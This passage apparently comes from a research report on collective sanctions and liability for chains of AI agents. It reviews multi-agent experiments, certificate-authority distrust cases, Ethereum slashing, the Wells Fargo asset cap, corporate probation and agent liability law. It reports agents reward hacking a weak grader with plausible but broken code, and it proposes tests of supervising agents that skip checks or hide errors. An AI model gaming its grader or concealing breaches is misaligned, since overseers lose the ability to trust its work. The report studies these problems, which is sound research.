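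A model that can work out when free-riding is profitable might also work out when a penalty makes it unprofitable. One of Bin Tareaf's tests fits this idea. Agents could accept an offer of between 10 and 50 points or refuse it and receive 40, so they should have refused any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models switched from refusing to accepting at the right point, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. A fine is unlikely to deter a model that makes this mistake.

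*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooperation in a simulated fishery faded faster after the researchers switched off peer punishment, but the agents in that test were simple programs that followed fixed rules. The tests with language models varied whether agents could vote on a shared rule and learn from one another, but did not compare groups with and without punishment. Groups that could vote but not learn from one another lasted an average of 27 rounds, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. Agreeing on a rule may therefore help language-model agents cooperate, but these tests do not show how much sanctions add.

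### Ladders of sanctions in simulated markets

The governance graph in *Institutional AI* greatly reduced severe collusion in simulated markets. Ng and Shen tried an adapted version in a different market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. A monitoring program first warned any agent that cheated often or stopped producing, then fined it, and finally suspended it for three rounds.

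Only the original agents traded in the first 50 of the 200 rounds. Ng and Shen then added programs that always cheated, and there were 16 of these by the end. They also tried six other measures, including a mediator that could guarantee both sides of a trade. The table shows the total benefit to an average honest agent.

| Measure | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
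| Mediator that guarantees both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

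On average, the governance graph left honest agents no worse off in the first 50 rounds and about 13% better off in the last 50. It may have helped by suspending the added cheats or by influencing the original agents. It could not have deterred the added cheats, because their code made them cheat every time. Cutting ties worked even better, which gives some support to the ostracism that Leibo and colleagues propose. Public reputation scores did worse than communication alone, so publishing a record of each agent's conduct may not be enough.

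Paying to punish others was the worst measure even before the cheats arrived. The punishments may have destroyed more value than they protected, because each one cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. Ng and Shen attribute the result to agents leaving others to pay for punishment. That explanation is incomplete, because agents that never punished anyone should have done about as well as agents without the option, and the agents with the option did much worse.

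Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the 6.5% gap between the governance graph and communication alone could easily be due to chance. The 43% loss under costly punishment is less likely to be due to chance.

Stating the rules may achieve little without some enforcement. Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, describe norms alone as "cheap talk" for language-model agents. Compliance improved somewhat when the study combined norms with enforcement applied only some of the time. The agents' behaviour settled early and then persisted. If this holds more widely, an operator may get more from clear rules and enforcement at the start of a task than from later sanctions.

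### When one member cheats

A group can lose its good reputation without a formal sanction if others start to distrust all its members. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether one agent's misconduct has this effect. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then added scripted events to the agents' records, such as a member of their group getting caught cheating. Finally, each agent divided ten points between other agents and itself.

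In an experiment with 15 OpenAI models, one member's cheating affected what agents said about their group much more than how they treated its other members. On 14 of the models, agents gave the cheat almost no points, and at least 96% of them spent a point to disavow the cheat publicly. Agents on all 15 models also reported less pride in their group. But on 14 models, their favouritism towards the uninvolved members changed by less than one point out of ten.

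The result was different in another scenario, where two members repeatedly targeted an agent from their own group and the others did nothing to stop them. On 12 of the 15 models, the victim then gave far less even to members who had not taken part, and mostly kept the points for itself. The two scenarios differ in the agent's role as well as the group's response, since the agent was the victim in this one and an observer in the other. Still, agents that do not blame the three peers for the deletion of the records may blame them for staying silent about it.

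A group could repair some of the damage. In 14 of the 15 models, a public reprimand from the other members worked better than an apology or repayment from the offenders. In one of these models, favouritism towards the group eventually reached 9.3 points after a reprimand, compared with 6.9 after repayment, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 when nobody did anything. This supports judging peers by how they respond to a breach, because other agents can learn about the rest of the group from that response.

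Agents on three models became much less willing to pay to disavow a cheat when the rest of their group excused the cheating. Tolerance of cheating could therefore spread if an operator relies on peer enforcement. Willingness to pay also differed between models. All the agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 disavowed the cheat, compared with 12% on Sonnet 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5.

Repeated behaviour did affect the reputation of the whole group. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents that had watched their group's members favour one another also favoured strangers with the same group name. A new agent may therefore benefit from its group's history before it has done anything, much as Leibo and colleagues propose that a new agent should inherit its creator's reputation. But Chen mostly measured how agents treated their own group, and an outsider, such as a client deciding whether to trust a firm with its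 data, might react quite differently to a single disaster.

### Team scores in training

Developers who train a team of agents can give the whole team one score, so that every member shares the consequences of another member's mistake. They can instead score agents separately, either by giving each one its own grade or by estimating what each added to the team's result.

In a small Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park compared these methods. Teams of three language-model agents solved programming problems. A weaker model read their discussion and code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which Park used to train the agents. The weaker model could not see the tests that showed whether the code worked, so the agents could earn a high score with code that merely looked good. Exploiting a flawed score this way is called reward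 hacking.

Under the team score, all three agents received the same reward. Under individual grades, the weaker model also scored each agent's contribution directly. Under marginal credit, Park replaced one agent's contribution with a new attempt, left the others unchanged, and rewarded the agent for the difference in the team's score. For example, if the replacement lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.7, the agent's credit would be 0.1. This resembles the marginal contribution that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to assign blame.

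After training, Park tested the teams on 50 new problems and repeated the whole process five times.

| Training reward | Average score from the weaker model | Share of problems solved | Over-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for the whole team | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Individual grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Marginal credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Individual grades were no better than a team score. Under both, the weaker model gave too much reward for orderly discussion and plausible code. Marginal credit nearly eliminated this over-reward and produced the most working code. This suggests that singling out an individual agent for a penalty in training is not enough if the grader judges that agent inaccurately. For example, a supervising agent trained on grades for its review notes might learn to write notes that merely look good.

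Park found little sign that agents under the team score left the work to others, the main problem in Holmstrom's theory of teams. But the project used only one pair of small models on short programming tasks. Marginal credit needs an extra evaluation for every agent, which would take a lot of computation in a large team. Low scores for a whole team are the closest thing to a collective sanction in these experiments, but the agents faced no threatened penalty that they could anticipate and avoid.

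### The missing test of supervisors

| Experiment | Who bore the consequence | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Guardrails Between Agents* | The agent named in a proven report | Loss of points |
| *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* | The reported agent, or in one design a mistaken reporter | Removal |
| Bin Tareaf; Teo | Any agent that another player chose | Loss of points |
| Ng and Shen | Individual traders | Fines, suspension, lost partners or points |
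| Chen | The offender, and sometimes the rest of its group | Fewer points from other agents |
| Park | The whole team in one version | Lower reward in training |

None of these experiments penalized a supervising agent for a worker agent's breach, and none put a group of peers on probation. Most of the agents were equals, and the monitors and judges that oversaw them faced no penalty for missing a breach. The experiments therefore did not test whether AI agents fit Arlen's prediction that a supervisor penalized for every discovered breach may prefer not to look for breaches.

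In a direct and fairly simple test, a supervising agent would review a worker agent's plans and could spend part of its budget on checking them more closely. The experimenters would plant errors in some plans so that they knew how many the supervisor missed. The first version would penalise only the worker. The second would penalise the supervisor for every discovered error, and the third would do so only when it had skipped the check or hidden what it found. If the prediction holds for agents, the supervisor should check least often in the second version.

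The penalty would have to exceed what the supervising agent gained by skipping the check. In CoordX World, the penalty for crime was not larger than the gain. In some runs, the experimenters should announce a penalty but never apply it, to separate the effect of the announcement from that of the sanction. They could then add peers with access to the logs, and compare how often these peers reported an error when the whole group faced probation with how often they did so when only the agents that stayed silent faced it.

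## Existing systems that sanction chains

Outside the laboratory, browser makers, cryptocurrency networks, bank regulators and courts have penalised human and corporate supervisors for years. Their records involve real money and cover long periods, but they have no comparison group because nobody assigned the sanctions at random.

### Web certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate, a signed file that links the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. The signer is a certificate authority, a company that should first verify that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser maker keeps a list of authorities' root certificates. An authority uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign website certificates. It may also let partner companies check applicants on its behalf.

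A browser maker can remove a certificate authority's root from its list of trusted roots, but it cannot fine the authority. After the removal, visitors to any site that depends on that root see a full-page warning. This sanction can affect thousands of website owners whose only connection with the breach is that they bought a certificate from that authority.

In 2015, the security company Symantec owned several of the oldest certificate authorities, including VeriSign and Thawte. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, for five organisations including Google. Google found several more in a few minutes by searching public logs of certificates. Symantec then did another audit and reported 164 more certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

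Google's first sanction against Symantec was added monitoring, which did almost no harm to website owners. From 1 June 2016, Symantec had to record every new certificate in the public logs, or Google's products might show a warning. Google also asked why Symantec's own audit had missed certificates that outsiders could easily find. It expected an outside auditor to check, among other things, whether anyone could tamper with Symantec's internal records.

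A second set of doubtful certificates became public in January 2017. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the proposal that Google's Chrome team made that March. The number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said it had wrongly issued only 127.

At least four outside organisations could make Symantec's systems issue certificates, and the Chrome team concluded that Symantec had not supervised them properly. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had also known of security weaknesses at these organisations for some time. Google therefore held Symantec responsible for its own failures to supervise and disclose, as well as for its partners' mistakes. Symantec's failure to disclose the weaknesses fits the theory that supervisors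 conceal problems they expect to be punished for, but disorganisation could also explain it.

The March proposal resembled group probation. New Symantec certificates would last at most nine months. Chrome would also reject existing certificates with long lives, lowering the maximum in steps from 33 months to 27, 21, 15 and then nine. For at least a year, Chrome would stop showing the company names of Symantec's customers in the address bar. If Symantec failed again, all its customers could move elsewhere within nine months.

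Google did not want to cut Symantec off at once because so many sites depended on it. In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. A small authority might have had less time. In the discussion that Markham opened at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, one participant complained that Symantec was behaving as if it were too big to fail. Others recalled that browsers had abruptly dropped DigiNotar, a Dutch authority whose business was much smaller and mostly national.

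The final plan of July 2017 was slower to take effect but more severe. Chrome would stop trusting certificates from before 1 June 2016 in April 2018, and everything else from Symantec's old systems that October. In the meantime, another company would run a replacement system. Symantec chose DigiCert, then agreed to sell it the whole certificate business. Chrome 65 also rejected anything the old systems issued after 1 December 2017, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Google exempted a few subordinate authorities that had their own operations and audits, although they depended on Symantec's roots.

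Compulsory logging began on 1 June 2016. Anyone could inspect the certificates issued after that date, so leaving them in place for a few more months was less dangerous. The evidence from logging, which the first, mild sanction had required, let Google treat some customers less harshly under the second. Similarly, an operator that starts keeping independent logs after a small breach may be able to restrict fewer agents after a large one.

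### What removal cost the websites

A shop that bought a three-year certificate from Symantec in May 2016 had to replace it by April 2018, more than a year early. If the replacement came from Symantec's old systems, the shop had to replace that one too by October 2018. DigiCert offered free replacements, but the shop still had to notice the problem and install them. In April 2018, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned owners who had not yet acted that their sites would break in Chrome and other major browsers.

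Google had moved the first deadline from August 2017 to April 2018, partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. In the discussion at Mozilla, Alex Gaynor thought four months was plenty of time to replace a certificate and that authorities should not gain by dragging out the process. Vincent Lynch, whose employer sold Symantec certificates, preferred one date for both browsers because two would complicate the work for site owners. Mozilla later postponed its final step, planned for October 2018, because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject.

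Symantec's shareholders kept some value despite the sanction, because DigiCert paid Symantec 950 million dollars in cash and gave it a stake of about 30% in DigiCert's business. The price would presumably have been higher without the sanction, but nobody knows by how much.

In its next major case, Google sanctioned the certificate authority Entrust but spared its existing customers. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would reject only certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. A site with an older certificate could keep using it until it expired and then buy the next one elsewhere.

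Such a cut-off needs a date that the authority cannot falsify. WoSign, a Chinese authority, backdated certificates in 2016 to evade an earlier deadline. Chrome therefore relies on the time stamp that a public log adds to each certificate. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), said the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, a few months later.

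Chrome used the same method in 2025 against two certificate authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) cites a year of worrying conduct and a "loss of integrity". The change does not affect certificates logged by 31 July 2025.

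In October 2026, a researcher told Google that anyone could recover the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Private keys should be enormous random numbers, but India's cyber security agency said these were all below 256, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). An attacker could try every possibility. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone with such a key could impersonate any website to a browser that still trusted the certificate.

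Chrome blocked the intermediates the same day. It then removed the root above them, although Google had found no website certificates issued under the weak keys. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports eMudhra's initial estimate that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. eMudhra later said the change affected one group of customers in the United States. India's technology ministry described the effects on Indian sites as brief and very limited, but it did so before Chrome removed the root. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government sites would not load.

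Chrome treated eMudhra's second root differently. Nobody had shown that any key under it was weak, but the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) describes the company's answers about its handling of keys as inadequate. Chrome therefore stopped accepting certificates under this root that first appeared in a log after 16 November 2026. Existing customers kept their certificates.

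| Authority | Did existing certificates stop working early? | New certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Yes, in two stages | Accepted only from the replacement system |
| Entrust, 2024 | No | Rejected after 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | No | Rejected after 31 July 2025 |
| eMudhra, first root, 2026 | Yes | Rejected |
| eMudhra, second root, 2026 | No | Rejected after 16 November 2026 |

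According to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026), another certificate authority, Sectigo, had signed a second certificate for each of the six weak eMudhra intermediates used for websites. Both companies revoked their certificates, and Apple blocked all twelve. Apple also blocked eMudhra's root, but its notice does not list Sectigo's root as blocked. Sectigo has far more customers, so blocking its root would have disrupted many more sites for little extra protection once the twelve certificates were blocked.

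### Did removal make other authorities more careful?

Removal clearly contains the harm, because an authority's mistakes can no longer affect users whose browsers reject its certificates. There is little sign that it leads authorities to reform. Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate businesses, and five days after the researcher's report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* had encouraged Entrust to show genuine change, but a company has little time to do so once the most popular browser rejects its certificates.

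It is much harder to know whether these removals deterred other authorities. Google removed Entrust for six years of failures that began around 2018, when Symantec's removal was nearly complete, so Entrust had seen what could happen to a far larger competitor. Other authorities may have become more careful, but counting their reported mistakes would not settle this, because public logs also made mistakes easier to find. Counting removed roots would not settle it either, because some root changes are routine housekeeping, such as those to Google and Amazon roots in Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (2026).

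A supervisory chain of AI agents could copy several features of the certificate system. A few model suppliers could enforce a decision for almost everyone, much as a handful of browser makers can. A supplier could also imitate the cut-off date by letting a sanctioned firm's agents finish their current jobs but refusing them new ones. The supplier would need an independent record of when each job began, and it should not let the agents finish if they might delete another database.

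Other features of the certificate system would be harder to copy. A website can buy an equivalent certificate from another authority in minutes, but a client may need months to move its records and instructions to another firm's agents. A distrusted authority also cannot return under a new name as easily as an agent can, because browser makers require audits and a long review before they accept a new root certificate.

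### Deposits that validators can lose

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, relies on programs called validators to propose and vote on additions to a shared record of transactions. The owner of each validator deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting proposals or votes, the network takes part of its deposit and expels it, a penalty called slashing. Attribution is nearly perfect because the two signatures are the proof, and anyone can check them.

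Since an upgrade in May 2025, the immediate penalty for slashing has been only 1/4,096 of the balance, or about 0.008 ether on a deposit of 32. A second penalty follows about 18 days later and depends on how many other validators the network has slashed. This correlation penalty is

B × min(3S/T, 1),

where B is the validator's balance, S is the total balance of all validators slashed within a period of about 36 days, and T is the total balance of all active validators. The period covers roughly 18 days on either side of the validator's own slashing.

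| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Correlation penalty on 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0096 |
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 32 |

The reasoning is that an isolated offence is probably an accident, while many at once may be an attack. The combined penalty grows with the square of the share of stake held by the slashed validators. If validators with 1% of the stake offend, they lose a combined 0.03% of all stake, and if validators with 10% offend, they lose 3%.

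Each validator's penalty depends on what others did, but validators that broke no rule pay nothing, so this system is gentler on innocent members than group probation. It can still be harsh on someone who makes an honest mistake, because the penalty is a hundred times larger if strangers with 1% of the stake make the same mistake in the same few weeks than if strangers with 0.01% do.

The penalty also gives owners a reason to avoid widely used software. A bug that causes conflicting signatures could cost an owner the entire deposit if a third of the network runs the same program, but very little if hardly anyone does. By some estimates, about two-thirds of validators ran a program called Prysm in early 2022, and that share fell below half within months. Developers were also campaigning for more varied software then, so the penalty may not fully explain the fall.

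This idea suits AI agents that share a model. A marketplace could charge each operator more for a breach when many agents on the same model committed it in the same month, which would reward operators for choosing different models. Operators would need to know how widely others used each model. The marketplace would also have to decide which breaches counted as the same, since two deletions of client records might come from one flaw in the model or from two badly written instructions.

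Ethereum has slashed far fewer than one in a thousand of its validators. One possible reason is that owners fear the penalty, but standard validator software also keeps a list of what it has signed and refuses to sign anything that conflicts with it. Most known cases were accidents. In February 2021, 75 validators run by the company Staked were slashed after a change to its set-up stopped the software from keeping that list reliably. Staked promised to compensate its customers. A penalty cannot stop an operator from making a mistake it is unaware of, but it can make the operator more careful when changing its systems.

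### When backers lose money too

On some networks, people who do not run a validator can add their money to a validator's stake and share the earnings. On the Cosmos Hub, these backers lose the same proportion of their money as the validator does when it is penalised. The penalty has long been 5% for signing conflicting blocks and 0.01% for being offline too long. Backers cannot avoid it by moving their money after the offence, because the network can still deduct the penalty for about three weeks.

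Backers can see a validator's fees and past record, but they can't tell whether its staff are about to start a second copy of it by mistake. In this respect, they are more like a bank's depositors than the villagers who guaranteed one another's loans. This weakens the argument, which Levinson makes, that this rule gives backers a reason to choose validators carefully.

Other networks do not slash backers, or let them choose whether to take the risk. Cardano does not slash anyone. Since 2024, Tezos token holders have been able to delegate their tokens without risk of slashing, or stake them, which risks slashing but gives the tokens more weight and usually earns more. Because stakers are usually paid more for taking the risk, accepting it is a more meaningful choice than agreeing to standard terms would be.

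Polkadot long made backers share validators' losses, but its developers have since added a software setting that exempts them. One argument for the exemption is convenience. If backers' money is not at risk, the network does not have to hold it for 28 days after they ask to withdraw it. But the validator's own deposit then has to be large enough to deter misconduct by itself. Networks that penalize backers also differ from those that don't in their software, size and rewards, so comparing their offence rates would give only weak evidence of the rule's effect.

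Of these systems, staking is the closest to the deposits proposed for AI agents, because software holds the money and collects the penalty automatically. But violations by agents are harder to prove. A short program can detect two conflicting signatures, while a plan that deletes 40,000 records might be a disaster or exactly what the client asked for. Automatic penalties would therefore suit narrow rules, such as a ban on deleting anything without a recorded backup, much better than a general duty to take care.

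### A cap on a whole bank

Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. By September 2016, when regulators fined the bank 185 million dollars, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees for this. Most of them worked at the lower levels of the chain, and the managers who set and enforced the targets faced few consequences at first.

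On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve sanctioned Wells Fargo as a whole by barring it from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about 1.95 trillion dollars. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Federal Reserve cited widespread abuse of customers and failures of oversight by the board, so the order penalised poor supervision as well as the original misconduct.

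To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk control, get the Federal Reserve to approve them, carry them out and pass an independent review. These conditions had no fixed end date. The original timetable allowed for an independent review by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

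The cap on Wells Fargo's assets also risked hurting people who needed loans. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve let the bank leave emergency loans to small businesses out of the total. To keep the bank from profiting from this exception, the Fed required it to give up any benefits from those loans, for example by donating them to charities that supported small businesses.

Shareholders bore much of the cost. Wells Fargo's shares dropped about 9% on the first trading day after the announcement, while the American market dropped about 4%. People who bought shares later paid a price that already reflected the cap, so the loss fell mainly on those who held shares in February 2018, including savers in pension funds. The bank also turned away some large corporate deposits to stay below the limit.

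Some senior managers received separate penalties. In 2020, John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a $17.5 million fine and a ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years of probation.

Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by more than half and Bank of America's by more than 40%, while Wells Fargo's hardly changed. The cap clearly restricted Wells Fargo's size, but the bank might not have kept pace with the other two even without it. JPMorgan bought a failed competitor, and Wells Fargo sold several businesses. Wells Fargo's damaged reputation would probably have slowed its growth anyway.

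The cap's effect on conduct is even harder to judge. In December 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of people with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. Much of that conduct predated the cap, and regulators were examining the bank unusually closely, so the order is not good evidence that the cap failed. The bank did eventually satisfy the reviewers, but without a similar bank that faced only a fine, nobody can say whether the cap made it do so sooner.

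An operator or model supplier could cap the number of tasks a firm's agents perform until an outside reviewer approves the firm's controls. Unlike a limit on computing power, a task cap would not reduce the supervising agent's capacity for checking. But it would only hurt a firm that wants to do more work than the cap allows, and it would depend on reliable counting. Wells Fargo had to publish audited accounts, whereas a firm running agents could evade the cap by sending extra tasks through a sister company that uses another supplier.

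### Corporate probation and outside monitors

American courts can put a convicted company on probation, usually alongside a fine. The federal sentencing guidelines call for probation in several situations, including when a company with at least 50 employees lacks an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, or when a company committed a similar offence within the previous five years. Probation lasts at most five years. A judge can require a compliance programme, regular reports and unannounced inspections of the company's books. If the company breaks the terms, the judge can make them stricter, extend the probation or sentence the company again.

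The guidelines also reduce the fine for a company that already had an effective compliance programme or reported its own offence. The US Sentencing Commission found in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over thirty years had received the reduction for an effective programme. This does not prove that such programmes seldom work, because a company whose programme prevents crime is never sentenced, and prosecutors often decline to charge a company that has a good one.

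The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric shows how little probation can achieve in a bad case. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company of safety offences and of obstructing investigators, and in January 2017 a judge sentenced it to five years of probation with an outside monitor. In November 2018, one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended in January 2022, the supervising judge, William Alsup, called the company "a continuing menace to California".

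But the line that started the fire was about a century old, and the company had neglected it long before the sentence. The monitor at first concentrated on gas pipelines, the subject of the conviction. Alsup added conditions about clearing trees near power lines only after the fires. The same could happen with agents if an operator put them on probation for deletions and watched only for those, and their next failure was an email to the wrong client. The company's customers were also in a difficult position, since most could not choose another supplier.

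Prosecutors can also require a company to accept an outside monitor as part of a settlement that avoids a conviction. Typically, the company proposes candidates, the prosecutors approve one and the company pays. A monitor who hopes for similar work may therefore not want a reputation for being difficult. Monitors' reports are also often secret. In 2017, an American appeals court refused to make public a monitor's report on the bank HSBC. If the firm under review pays the monitor, clients should at least be able to see what the monitor checked.

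There is little evidence on repeat offending. In 2021, the US Department of Justice said that between 10% and 20% of its major criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with it before. That figure does not separate companies with monitors from those without. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because prosecutors tend to require monitors for the companies they trust least. Those companies might reoffend more often than others even if the monitors prevented some offences.

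*What Works?*, a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found the most consistent deterrent effects when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and education. The evidence for any single measure was weaker. This fits the Wells Fargo case, where fines, dismissals, an asset cap and outside reviews overlapped. That overlap also makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them.

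AI agents would make the missing comparison easier to obtain. An operator with 200 similar teams of agents could randomly assign 100 to group probation and leave the others under ordinary supervision, whereas no court would assign convicted companies to probation at random. The operator could plant the same errors in both groups' tasks and count how many each group reported. To measure lasting effects, it would have to keep testing after the probation ended.

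## Law and reported incidents

Browser makers and bank regulators can sanction a company directly, but a client whose records were deleted by an AI agent may have to go to court. Courts already have several rules for making one party pay for harm that another helped to cause. Judges developed these rules for people and companies, so some fit a chain of AI agents better than others.

### How liability spreads along a chain

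The client's simplest claim is for breach of contract, because the firm destroyed the database it was hired to tidy. The client doesn't have to work out which of the five agents was at fault. But software contracts often cap what the supplier owes. If rebuilding the records costs 100,000 and the contract limits claims to a year's fees of 12,000, the client is 88,000 short and has a reason to look for someone else to sue.

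Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It fits AI agents awkwardly because it requires an employee who has committed a legal wrong, and software is not a legal person. It fits better if a human employee carelessly approved the plan. Even then, the employer is not liable for everything an employee does. Arbel and colleagues point out that a shop is not normally liable when an employee kills people for private reasons. Companies are also not usually liable for wrongs by independent contractors, so in the four-company chain from A to D, A's operator would not automatically be liable for a wrong by D's operator.

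Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers another route. *Governing AI Agents* draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under the Restatement, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to its principal for what the subagent does. It may normally appoint one only in an emergency or if it reasonably believes the principal consents. If A's operator counted as the client's agent and passed the database to three other companies without asking the client, it might have exceeded its authority before D deleted anything.

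Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for negligent supervision when its own negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent causes harm. The client would point out that the firm gave the worker agent far more access than the job needed and let it run an untested plan. The harm must also have been foreseeable. The firm could not have predicted the exact search rule, but it could easily have predicted that an agent able to delete records might delete the wrong ones.

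Even if the three peers had no duty to report, the logs they held belonged to the firm, so the client can argue that the firm should have known about the failed backup. The firm might reply that no company reads every log its software produces.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The client could bring such a claim against the developer of the model or the maker of the software that runs the agents. The client would have to show that the product was defective and that the firm had not misused it. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and product liability there generally excludes purely financial losses.

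The question of defects is harder for a chain of agents. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the rules on component parts assume somebody chose the parts in advance. When one company's agent selects another company's agent during a task, it is unclear whether the first agent's developer has "assembled" a product.

When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the client collect the full amount from one of them, which can then recover shares from the others. Suppose the client loses 100,000 and a court finds the worker agent's company 50% responsible, the supervising agent's company 30% and the company that hosted the database 20%. The worker agent's company has no money.

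| Rule | Supervising agent's company pays | Host pays | Client's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 80,000, after recovering 20,000 from the host | 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided between the other two | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Each pays only its own share | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

This is milder than a collective sanction, because a company that did nothing wrong pays nothing. But a solvent company can pay far more than its share, and either it or the client has to cover the missing half. California uses both approaches. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding records, but each pays only its own share for losses such as pain and suffering.

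Any division into shares needs evidence, and Srinivasan argues that most chains of agents do not record what passes between them.

### The position in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

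The directive also allows a company that supplies a defective component to be held liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, so the developer of a model used in a chain of agents may have to pay. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and none can reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party that also contributed.

None of this would help the client whose records were deleted. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. A family could claim for photographs that an agent deleted, but a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

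Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its AI did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault. The firm therefore cannot argue that the worker agent acted by itself, but it can blame the model's developer or the database host.

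Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. Its wording seems to cover all of them, but the bigger difficulty is that each can still blame the others. She proposes compulsory logs at every handover between agents, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. That would give the client an obvious party to sue, but it could be the wrong one. In the running example, the operator wrote the supervising agent's instructions and decided what the worker agent could delete.

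The best-known court decisions concern simpler systems than chains of agents. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal heard that Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

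The same year, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its hiring software to screen applicants. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone, but the ruling suggests that a company further down a chain can be directly liable when others delegate decisions to its software. Neither case required a judge to divide responsibility among several AI agents.

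According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes one of the bills before Congress, by Senator Mark Warner, which would create a federal framework for consumer agents. That framework might not cover a business whose database an agent deleted.

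### Working out which AI did it

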